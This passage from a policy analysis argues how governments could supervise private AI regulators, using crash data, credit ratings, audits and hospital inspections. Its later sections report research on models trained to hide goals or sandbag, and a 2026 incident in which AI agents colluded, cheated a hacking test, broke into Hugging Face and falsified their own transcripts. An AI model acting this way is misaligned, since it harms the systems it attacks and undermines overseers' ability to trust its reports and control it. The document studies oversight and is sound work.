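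The same test that would take 180 years for the regulator with five clients would take about eleven weeks for Waymo's fleet. Human drivers on comparable roads have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. An agency could tell a fleet with that rate from one with twice the rate after about 43 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

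The safer a fleet becomes, the longer the agency has to wait to detect a change in its crash rate. To tell whether Waymo's rate of serious crashes had doubled, it would need data from about 800 million miles of driving, or nearly four years at the present pace. Injury crashes of any severity are about 60 times as common, so detecting a doubling in their rate would take less than a month. An agency that wants early warning therefore has to track all injury crashes and assume that the rate of serious ones rises and falls with the total.

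A small sample can also make a fleet look safer than it is. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying its cars had caused no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, independently compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers, and its findings support Waymo's main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Such a comparison takes a lot of work. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then decided case by case whether a reasonable person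 would have called the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes.

This work required patience and knowledge of traffic statistics, but not an understanding of Waymo's software, so an ordinary transport agency could do it. Missing data was a bigger obstacle. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. A private regulator with those other companies as clients would have no measurable record. A government could fix this by requiring companies to disclose their mileage, which takes legal power but very little expertise.

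### Comparing regulators with one another

An agency that can compare several regulators doesn't have to know what crash rate a competent one should achieve. The economist Andrei Shleifer called this idea "yardstick competition" in 1985. He was writing about local monopolies, such as hospitals or power companies, whose regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. In his scheme, the regulator sets each firm's price at the average cost of the other firms, so a firm that cuts its costs keeps the savings, and a firm that wastes money can't charge its customers for the waste.

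In a regulatory market, the agency would compare the harm caused by one private regulator's clients with the average for the clients of all the other regulators. If a new kind of attack made every model less safe, this comparison would account for it, whereas every regulator might fail a fixed target.

Comparing regulators with each other takes more data than comparing one with a fixed target, because the agency has to estimate both rates. To tell a regulator with a 2% incident rate from one with a 1% rate, it needs roughly 1,800 developer-years from each, about twice as many as with a fixed target. Testing several regulators also raises the risk of a false accusation. If the agency tests five strict regulators, with a 5% risk of error for each, it has about a 23% chance of wrongly judging at least one of them lax. If all the regulators are equally lax, the agency can't detect it by comparing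 them.

Differences between clients are a harder problem, like differences between the roads that fleets of cars drive on. According to Waymo, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a regulator whose clients drove only in San Francisco could look four times as lax as an equally good one whose clients drove only in Phoenix. Shleifer proposed adjusting for differences that the government can observe, and Waymo does something similar by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But adjusting requires knowing which differences matter. Decades of research have identified them for cars. For frontier models, they might include how well the model can plan, whether it can use laboratory equipment and who its customers are, and deciding how much weight to give each requires knowledge of AI.

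Developers also choose their regulators, so the groups that different regulators oversee are unlikely to be alike even after adjustment. Careful developers may choose a strict regulator, which would make it look better than it is. The most skilled regulator could look worse than it is if developers of the riskiest systems chose it because nobody else could assess them. Similarly, surgeons who operate on the sickest patients may lose more of them however good the surgery is. If the agency punished high incident rates without allowing for differences in risk, skilled regulators would have good reason to turn risky clients away.

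### Near-misses and incident reports

Near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are much more common than harm itself. Suppose a strict regulator's clients average one near-miss a year each and a lax regulator's clients average two. The agency could then tell the regulators apart after nine developer-years of data instead of 900, and a regulator with five clients would supply those nine in less than two years.

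Aviation regulators have long used reports of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines a near midair collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other, or any event in which a pilot reports a risk of collision. Anyone with the flight data can check the distance. There is no comparable measure of how serious it is when a model explains one step in making a toxin. The incident is unimportant if the step is in every textbook, but it may be very serious if amateurs usually fail at that step. The agency would need a biologist to tell the difference, and an AI specialist to judge whether the user could have obtained the remaining steps.

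Even simple definitions can affect the figures. IIHS notes that until 2025, a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. The government has since brought the property-damage threshold closer to the one for ordinary drivers. An agency that compared reports from before and after the change might credit a private regulator with an improvement that came from the new definition.

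The number of reports also depends on how hard each regulator looks. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have 100 near-misses and a lax regulator's clients have 200. If the strict regulator discovers 80% of its clients' near-misses and the lax one discovers 20%, they will report 80 and 40. The lax regulator would appear twice as good, although its clients had twice as many near-misses. To correct for this, the agency would have to find out how many near-misses each regulator missed, which means examining some of the developers' systems itself.

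If a government uses incident reports to punish regulators, each regulator gains by finding fewer incidents. American aviation deals with this problem by having NASA collect voluntary reports and remove the names. The aviation authority usually doesn't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. This encourages honesty and helps the industry learn, but anonymous reports can't show which private regulator is lax. A supervising agency would probably need both a confidential reporting system and a compulsory one with fairly narrow definitions.

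### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating looks well suited to supervision by results. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Defaults are visible and each rating has a known author, so anyone can later compare an agency's ratings with the defaults. The ten agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had more than 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. But defaults may come years after a rating, and many tend to come at once.

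The disaster of 2007 and 2008 involved securities that banks made by pooling thousands of home loans. Rating agencies often gave the top rating, AAA, to the portion held by investors with first claim on the borrowers' payments. These investors were safe as long as only a few borrowers defaulted at a time. The agencies' models greatly underestimated how many would default together if house prices fell across the country. When prices fell, the errors appeared almost all at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

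An invented example shows why a good record gave so little warning. Suppose house prices slump in one year out of 20, and 20% of an agency's AAA mortgage securities default in a slump but none default otherwise. The average default rate is then 1% a year. An agency with 10,000 such securities has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a slump, and so without a default. A supervisor who applied the 3/n rule to those 100,000 security-years would conclude that the default rate was below 0.003%, less than 1/300 of the true rate. The rule assumes independent events, but these securities default together, so the supervisor has only ten independent observations, one for each year, which is too few to rule out a slump every four years.

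Comparing the agencies wouldn't have helped much either, because the largest ones made similar mistakes about the same market. A supervisor who wanted to object in 2005 would have had to read the loan files or examine the models in detail, and know enough to see what was wrong.

Hadfield and Clark describe credit rating agencies as deliberately shielded from liability for errors and free of formal government oversight. Congress did not give the SEC power over them until 2006, and the SEC registered the first agencies in 2007, after they had rated many of the securities that were about to fail. Because there was hardly any public supervision, the case is poor evidence that such supervision fails. It is better evidence that relying on results can fail, because investors could see the agencies' record throughout and most of them still trusted the ratings.

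AI systems could fail together in a similar way. Hadfield and Clark mention attacks that get past the safeguards of public models such as ChatGPT by adding apparently meaningless strings of characters to a user's request. If one such attack worked on many developers' models, several private regulators with clean records could be found at about the same time to have missed the same weakness.

### What the SEC may examine

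Posner explains in *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)* that, after the crisis, Congress required the SEC to examine every registered rating agency once a year. But the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods that agencies use to produce them. In a staff report on the 2024 examinations, the SEC (2025) says that its examiners therefore don't assess the quality of an agency's methods, models or ratings, that registration is not a "seal of approval", and that users must judge the ratings for themselves.

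The restriction has a reasonable purpose, because about 77% of outstanding ratings are of government securities and a government that could dictate rating methods might be tempted to improve its own grade. Governments are seldom the developers being examined in AI, so this danger is smaller there and lawmakers need not copy the restriction into a regulatory market.

The SEC's examiners can still check whether an agency follows its own methods, controls conflicts of interest and handles complaints. In 2013 they found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that all the large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records (Carrier Management, 2013). In 2024 they reported violations at eight of the ten agencies. At one large agency, an analyst had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. At a small one, a senior employee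 involved in sales had talked to an analyst about the need to change many ratings, and the agency then hastily called a rating committee. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings.

These discoveries are useful because they concern the commercial pressures that can make an examiner lenient. The procedure is much worse at detecting incompetence, because an agency that carefully applies a bad model will pass. It can also miss plain mistakes. One medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to a company's rating for about five years. The chair of the agency's own rating committee discovered the error in 2023 and the agency reported it, so the SEC's annual examinations had evidently missed it.

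Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that a rating agency will correct it. In 2022 the examiners concluded that a small agency had issued a rating without gathering and analysing all the important facts. By the end of the 2024 examinations, the agency had still not made adequate changes.

The law does leave some room for judging results. Since 2010, when deciding whether to revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities, the SEC has had to consider whether the agency has failed over a sustained period to rate that class accurately. But its best-known case concerned false statements rather than inaccurate ratings. In 2013 the SEC accused a small agency, Egan-Jones, of making such statements in its application, and revoked its registrations for asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones applied again in October 2025. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings*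 (2026) questioned when the firm had started rating such securities, whether its investor references were valid and whether it had enough resources to produce ratings with integrity. The SEC rejected the application in August, but Egan-Jones (2026) points out that it kept its other registrations, and says that it warned of trouble at Enron and Lehman Brothers before the older agencies did.

*Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about one rating per analyst every two working days, if they did nothing else. A generalist supervisor can calculate this from outside the firm and might reasonably ask how the analysts manage it, but the ratio doesn't show that any of the ratings are wrong.

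The SEC also has fewer people to ask such questions. Its workforce shrank by 18%, with the largest losses in the divisions responsible for investment and credit ratings, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*.

### How accurate the ratings are

The best recent evidence on rating quality concerns private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower or to selected investors. American life insurers use them to work out how much capital they must hold against losses, so a generous rating saves them money. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that privately rated investments had grown from 1.5% to 12% of life insurers' bond portfolios, reaching $481 billion, according to Institutional Investor. They concluded that the ratings systematically understate risk, and that insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year.

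The researchers also found that privately rated bonds later suffered more impairments (losses in value that insurers had to recognise) than comparable publicly rated ones, according to a summary by KBRA (2026), a rating agency. KBRA objects that the study's main conclusions rest on assumptions that go beyond the data, Private Equity Wire reports. KBRA has an interest in the outcome, because it and Egan-Jones issue most of the private ratings that insurers use. Its objection still matters, because nobody can observe how the same bond would have performed with a public rating, so the researchers had to decide which bonds were comparable.

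In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago took a different approach, separating default risk from the risk that an investor can't easily sell a bond. They too found additional risk in privately rated bonds. They also found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed change to capital rules had sharply increased their use of private ratings, which suggests that some were looking for generous grades.

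Neither study shows whether public ratings have improved since 2008. But the SEC supervises the same agencies whether or not they publish a rating, so if the Columbia researchers are right, checking procedures has not been enough to keep private ratings as accurate as public ones. The studies also show that it is possible to supervise rating agencies by their results, though this took researchers who could separate several kinds of risk, and the industry still disputes their findings.

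The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the American states coordinate insurance regulation, accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC. It has since acknowledged that this may amount to "blind reliance", because the SEC doesn't judge the ratings. In August 2024 the association adopted a process for challenging an unreasonable rating and replacing it with an assessment by its own investment office. It can do this because the office employs people who can rate bonds.

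## Rechecking private regulators' work and testing them with planted faults

The insurance commissioners' investment office can replace a rating because its staff can rate the bond again. A supervising agency could check AI assessments the same way, without waiting for harm. It can recheck a sample of a private regulator's finished work. It can also give the regulator a system with a fault the agency already knows about and see whether the regulator reports it.

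Rechecking a private regulator's work requires reviewers who can tell good work from bad. In a planted-fault test, the person marking the results already knows what the fault is, so most of the skill goes into designing the test.

### Rechecking company audits

Until 2002 the large American accounting firms reviewed one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Deloitte's reviewers knew how to judge an audit, but any firm that criticised a competitor could expect the same treatment when it was reviewed. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy.

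The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick most audits because they look risky and some at random. They check only a few difficult areas of each audit, such as revenue or the value of loans, by reading the auditors' working papers and questioning the team. A serious deficiency means the auditors signed their opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

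In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% a year earlier. At the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick riskier ones. But 20% is still high for firms that have been inspected every year for two decades.

The PCAOB's inspectors are about as expert as the auditors they check. Most are experienced auditors themselves, and many used to work for the firms they now inspect. This expertise is expensive. The PCAOB budgeted about $400 million for 2025 and about $362 million for 2026, and has had roughly 900 staff, about half of them in inspections. It examines perhaps 700 to 900 audits a year, or around half a million dollars per audit, although the budget also covers writing standards and bringing disciplinary cases.

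Even so, the PCAOB usually inspects only 50 to 60 of the several hundred audits done by each of the four largest firms. At a recheck rate of 8%, the inequality linking recheck rate and skill implies that even the skilled agency in the earlier example would have to threaten a loss about 21 times as large as the gain from being lax. The PCAOB has never come near to shutting down one of the four. In 2024 it imposed what was then its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm for cheating in training exams, an offence that a generalist could have proved.

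The inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States by whether the auditor's government let American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors work harder when a competent outsider might review their files.

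Private regulators must not be able to predict which of their files the government will recheck. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring former PCAOB staff. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits and improved the working papers before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI agency would probably face the same risk, because the people best able to recheck frontier assessments are also those whom private regulators most want to hire.

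### Rechecking hospital inspections

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before they can treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. To show that they meet these conditions, most hospitals pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them about every three years. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approves the accreditors. To check their work, CMS has state inspectors repeat the full inspection at a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. CMS calls these validation surveys.

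The accreditors missed many serious deficiencies. The Government Accountability Office (2004), in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*, looked at 500 validation surveys from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of the hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those, or about a quarter of the whole sample. By the mid-2010s, CMS was reporting to Congress a comparable figure of roughly 40% for all hospital accreditors.

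The state inspectors were not more expert than the accreditors. Many are nurses, and others specialise in fire safety. Some of the most common faults that accreditors missed concerned the building, such as fire doors that did not close or gaps in walls meant to stop smoke. Looking for these faults takes training, but no special knowledge of medicine. State inspectors also regularly inspect hospitals that have no accreditor, so they stay in practice. Hospitals do not pay them and cannot replace them with a competitor.

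CMS counts only the faults that the state found and the accreditor missed, which treats the state's inspectors as always right. Some of those faults, such as a broken fire door, may also have arisen in the weeks between the two visits. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected directly. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. Death rates after surgery were the same. The study can't rule out differences between the hospitals, but it gives no sign that patients are safer where the apparently stricter state agencies inspect, so the extra faults those agencies find may not be the ones that harm patients.

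CMS has sampled about 100 hospitals a year, or some 3% of those with accreditation. That is enough to judge an accreditor as large as the Joint Commission, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of rechecks, not the share of hospitals they cover. If 85 of the 100 are Joint Commission hospitals and the accreditor has missed serious faults at 40% of them, CMS can be fairly confident that the figure for all Joint Commission hospitals is between 30% and 50%. A frontier IVO could never supply a sample that large, so the agency would have to learn much more from each recheck.

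Shortages of money and staff limit the programme. Congress provides around $400 million a year for inspecting every kind of health facility, and most of it is spent on inspecting nursing homes. A Senate committee reported in 2023 that in most states at least a fifth of nursing-home inspectors' posts were vacant. Since 2018, CMS has also experimented with sending state inspectors to accompany the accreditor's team, which spares the hospital a second inspection. But the accreditor's team may be more thorough than usual when it knows it is being watched.

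For a long time CMS could do little with what it found. Until Congress changed the law in 2008, CMS could not withdraw the Joint Commission's authority over hospitals, however many faults the Joint Commission missed, because that authority came directly from a statute. In February 2024 CMS was still only proposing to require accreditors with poor results to submit a plan of correction.

| Programme | Who does the recheck | Expertise compared with those they check | Share of the work |
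|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB inspections | Experienced auditors, many from the large firms | About equal | Usually under 10% at the largest firms, and only parts of each audit |
| Hospital validation surveys | State inspectors, many of them nurses | Equal at best | About 3% of accredited hospitals, but the full inspection |

Both programmes employ people who can do the work they are checking. The hospital inspectors could rely on CMS's conditions, which already specified what makes a building safe, but an AI agency would have no equivalent.

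### Secretly ordering violations

Airport security has long used planted faults. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators had to know where people hide such things, but not how to build a scanner or read its images. To score the test, they only had to note whether anyone stopped them.

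The economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) that such tests can give a monitor a reason to look, as well as measure its performance. He considers a principal that can't see what a worker does and hires a monitor to watch, but can't see whether the monitor is watching either.

Suppose the monitor watches carefully, so the worker behaves. The monitor keeps finding nothing and can save effort by reporting "no violation" without looking. Once the worker realises this, the worker has no reason to behave. Paying the monitor for each violation it catches doesn't help, because there is nothing to catch when everybody complies. The bounties in Bova and colleagues' model have the same problem.

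In Rahman's model, the principal avoids this problem by occasionally and secretly telling the worker to commit a violation. When the principal has told the worker either to commit a violation or to behave, it knows what the monitor should report, so it can pay the monitor for reports that match its secret instructions.

Suppose that watching costs the monitor $10,000 each time, and that the principal orders a violation 5% of the time. These payments (the figures are invented) would be enough:

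| Principal's secret instruction | Monitor reports a violation | Monitor reports no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a violation (5% of cases) | $240,000 | $0 |
| Behave normally (95% of cases) | $0 | $12,632 |

A monitor that always gives the same report without looking, whether "violation" or "no violation", earns an average of $12,000, and guessing at random does no better. A monitor that looks and tells the truth earns $24,000, or $14,000 after the cost of the effort, so the monitor looks. The worker expects this and follows instructions, as long as the principal fines workers who were told to behave but are reported for a violation.

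The principal never gets perfect compliance, because it has to order some violations. It can come as close as it likes by ordering fewer, but it must then raise the reward. If it cuts the rate of ordered violations from 5% to 1%, it must pay the monitor $1.2 million for each planted violation the monitor reports. Rahman calls this approach virtual enforcement.

The scheme works only if the monitor does not know which instruction the worker received and the two do not collude, since a worker could easily warn the monitor that a violation is a test. Watching must also produce evidence, because no payment rule can reward a careful monitor over an idle one if both would submit the same pattern of reports. Finally, the principal must be able to tolerate an occasional violation, as it can with a mock bomb but not a real one.

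In a regulatory market, the developer is in the worker's position and the private regulator is in the monitor's. The agency might arrange for a developer to submit a model with a known fault. Collusion is a serious risk because the developer pays the regulator and has to deal with it again the next year. The agency could reduce that risk by making it an offence to reveal a test, or by preparing the faulty model itself.

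The bottom row of the table causes a different problem. Rahman's principal can refuse to pay for a report of a violation it did not order, because the worker has good reason to obey, but an agency can't assume that every model without a planted fault is safe. A fault that nobody planted may be the most important thing a private regulator ever reports, so it would be foolish to penalise the report. The agency can safely reward regulators for finding planted faults, but to deter false alarms it has to check whether the other reported faults are real, which takes the same expertise as any other recheck.

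Planting faults also helps the agency detect a regulator that is honest but incompetent, and it requires far less data than counting disasters. Suppose a competent regulator finds 80% of planted faults and a lax one finds 30%. If the agency plants ten faults and requires the regulator to find at least six, the competent regulator passes about 97% of the time and the lax one about 5%. Telling them apart by counting rare incidents could take 900 developer-years of data.

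Ten tests are hard to keep secret. A regulator of hiring software with 100 clients might not notice ten extra ones, but a frontier IVO with two assessments a year certainly would. For frontier models, the agency would probably have to hide the fault inside a real assessment, in a copy of a model that the developer was going to submit anyway. At two assessments a year, ten tests would take five years even if every assessment contained a planted fault.

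### Models trained to hide a goal

AI researchers have already built tests of this kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

The goal was to get high scores from a reward model, a second AI system that scores a model's answers during training. Reward models can have quirks that lead them to give high scores to bad answers. The researchers invented a set of such quirks and trained the model on documents describing them. One invented quirk was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the quirks and trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited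 quirks it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits.

Four teams who did not know the goal had three days to investigate. The three that found it had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways designed to reveal the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team failed to find the goal; it could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would.

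With four teams and one model, the study is too small to show how much each kind of access is worth. The successful teams also had an unusual advantage, since the training data included documents that explained the quirks. All the teams knew there was something to find, whereas a private regulator on a routine assignment might reasonably expect to find nothing. Still, the result suggests that governments should consider a regulator's access when they judge it by a planted fault. A skilled regulator that could only question the model might fail the test because it lacked access.

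Later studies used the same approach on a larger scale. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers gave the job to AI agents. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Those agents ran on models now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each trained in one of various ways to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The collection is useful for practice, but it would soon lose its value as a secret test because private regulators could study the same models.

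The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a harder test with outside collaborators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, as a dangerous model might do to pass a safety test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Every method that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A little extra training brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms.

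This matters for Weil's objection because it shows that a government can employ people who build realistic faults. It takes skill to choose a fault that might occur in practice, train it into a model without damaging the model's other abilities, confirm that it is there, and remove any sign that would give it away. If the fault is an obvious one, such as answering every recipe question with chocolate, finding it shows only that the private regulator asked about recipes.

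Planting faults is still less work than checking every developer. One small team can build a faulty model and give it to five private regulators in turn, as long as they don't share what they find. An official who could not find the fault alone can still check whether each report describes it. In terms of the earlier inequality, the agency can be right about planted cases nearly every time even if most of its staff could not assess a frontier model.

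The agency can plant only the faults it has thought of. If nobody at the agency knows that models can fail in very long conversations, nobody will build a test model that fails that way, and a private regulator that runs only short tests will pass. Whoever builds the test model also needs a suitable model to start from. A private regulator of frontier models would recognise a small public model at once, and a developer may be reluctant to hand over the weights of its best model.

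A cheaper kind of planted fault requires no training. The agency could have a developer leave a batch of records out of the files it gives the private regulator, then see whether the regulator notices. Two recent investigations of frontier developers suggest this test would be realistic.

### What it takes to recheck a frontier developer

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to examine what the agents had done.

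Three people, including one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised in a software store. Around 700 joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of which were extremely long.

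Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the credits for free. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Stan (2026) also points out this conflict in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

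The analysis agents were fast but unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. A reviewer who knew less about such models might have accepted the reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

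The investigators also had to check whether they had the right files. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger one. They then took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

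A good accountant could have designed that check but might not have suspected the transcripts. In about 7% of them, an agent had tampered with the record so that the agent appeared to have run a different command from the one it ran. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an examiner of AI systems evidently has to consider that the system may have altered the evidence.

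OpenAI controlled much of the exercise. It set the dates and the seven questions that the investigation could cover, and it could redact any non-public information. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, objected to these terms, and one argued that such an inquiry should not count as independent. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. An agency with a legal right to the evidence would not have this concern, because it would not need an invitation.

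If each of the ten assessments a year under the federal bill needed a recheck on this scale, the computing would cost about $4 million, a manageable sum close to 1% of the PCAOB's budget. Finding enough people who know when to distrust an AI agent's analysis would be harder than paying for the computing.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth intrusion. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other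 intrusions as serious.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to what a supervising agency would do, because they judge someone else's safety argument. The reviewers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and look for omissions. A review published in May (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

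In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, the danger that models will pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

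The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. From these, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

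So equally skilled reviewers who read only the published report would have judged the monitoring too favourably. California's agency will be in a similar position if it relies on IVOs' redacted annual summaries. It would need the full versions and someone who can recognise which of the withheld examples matter.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In October it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team, with company computers and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential details.

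The results of this closer look appeared in November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but after seeing extensive private data, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied on the same access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

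| METR's work in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | Agents had cooperated on a large scale to cheat the test and attack Hugging Face |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report | Risk probably low, but monitoring weaker than the public version suggested |
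| Automated research review, November | Internal report and extensive private data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Even with this access, much of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it. An agency that rechecked an IVO's assessment could therefore reach a different conclusion even if both had worked carefully. If the agency withdrew licences over such disagreements, it would punish some strict regulators along with the lax ones.

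METR is also the kind of organisation that governments would want to license as an IVO. If it became one, the supervising agency would need other, equally skilled people to recheck its work.

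## How delegation changes what the government itself knows

A government that hired people able to recheck METR's work would also have to keep their skills up to date. Critics of outsourcing argue that the expertise gap widens over time, because officials who stop doing a job lose the ability to judge how well others do it.

An agency that delegates testing can lose expertise through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. In an invented example, an agency has 40 specialists who have all tested AI models themselves, and it then hands the testing to private regulators. Each year 15% of the specialists leave, and the agency replaces them with people who have only read test reports. After five years about 18 of the original 40 remain, and after ten years about eight. Those who stay also fall behind, because developers have since replaced the models they learned on.

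The argument applies mainly to governments that have already built up some expertise, because an agency can't lose specialists it never had. If Connecticut's consumer department licenses others to test AI models, it gives up only the chance to learn by testing them itself.

### The intelligent customer

Nuclear power companies buy much of their engineering and safety analysis from contractors but remain legally responsible for plant safety. Nuclear regulators therefore expect each company to be an "intelligent customer". *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines this as the ability to know when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result.

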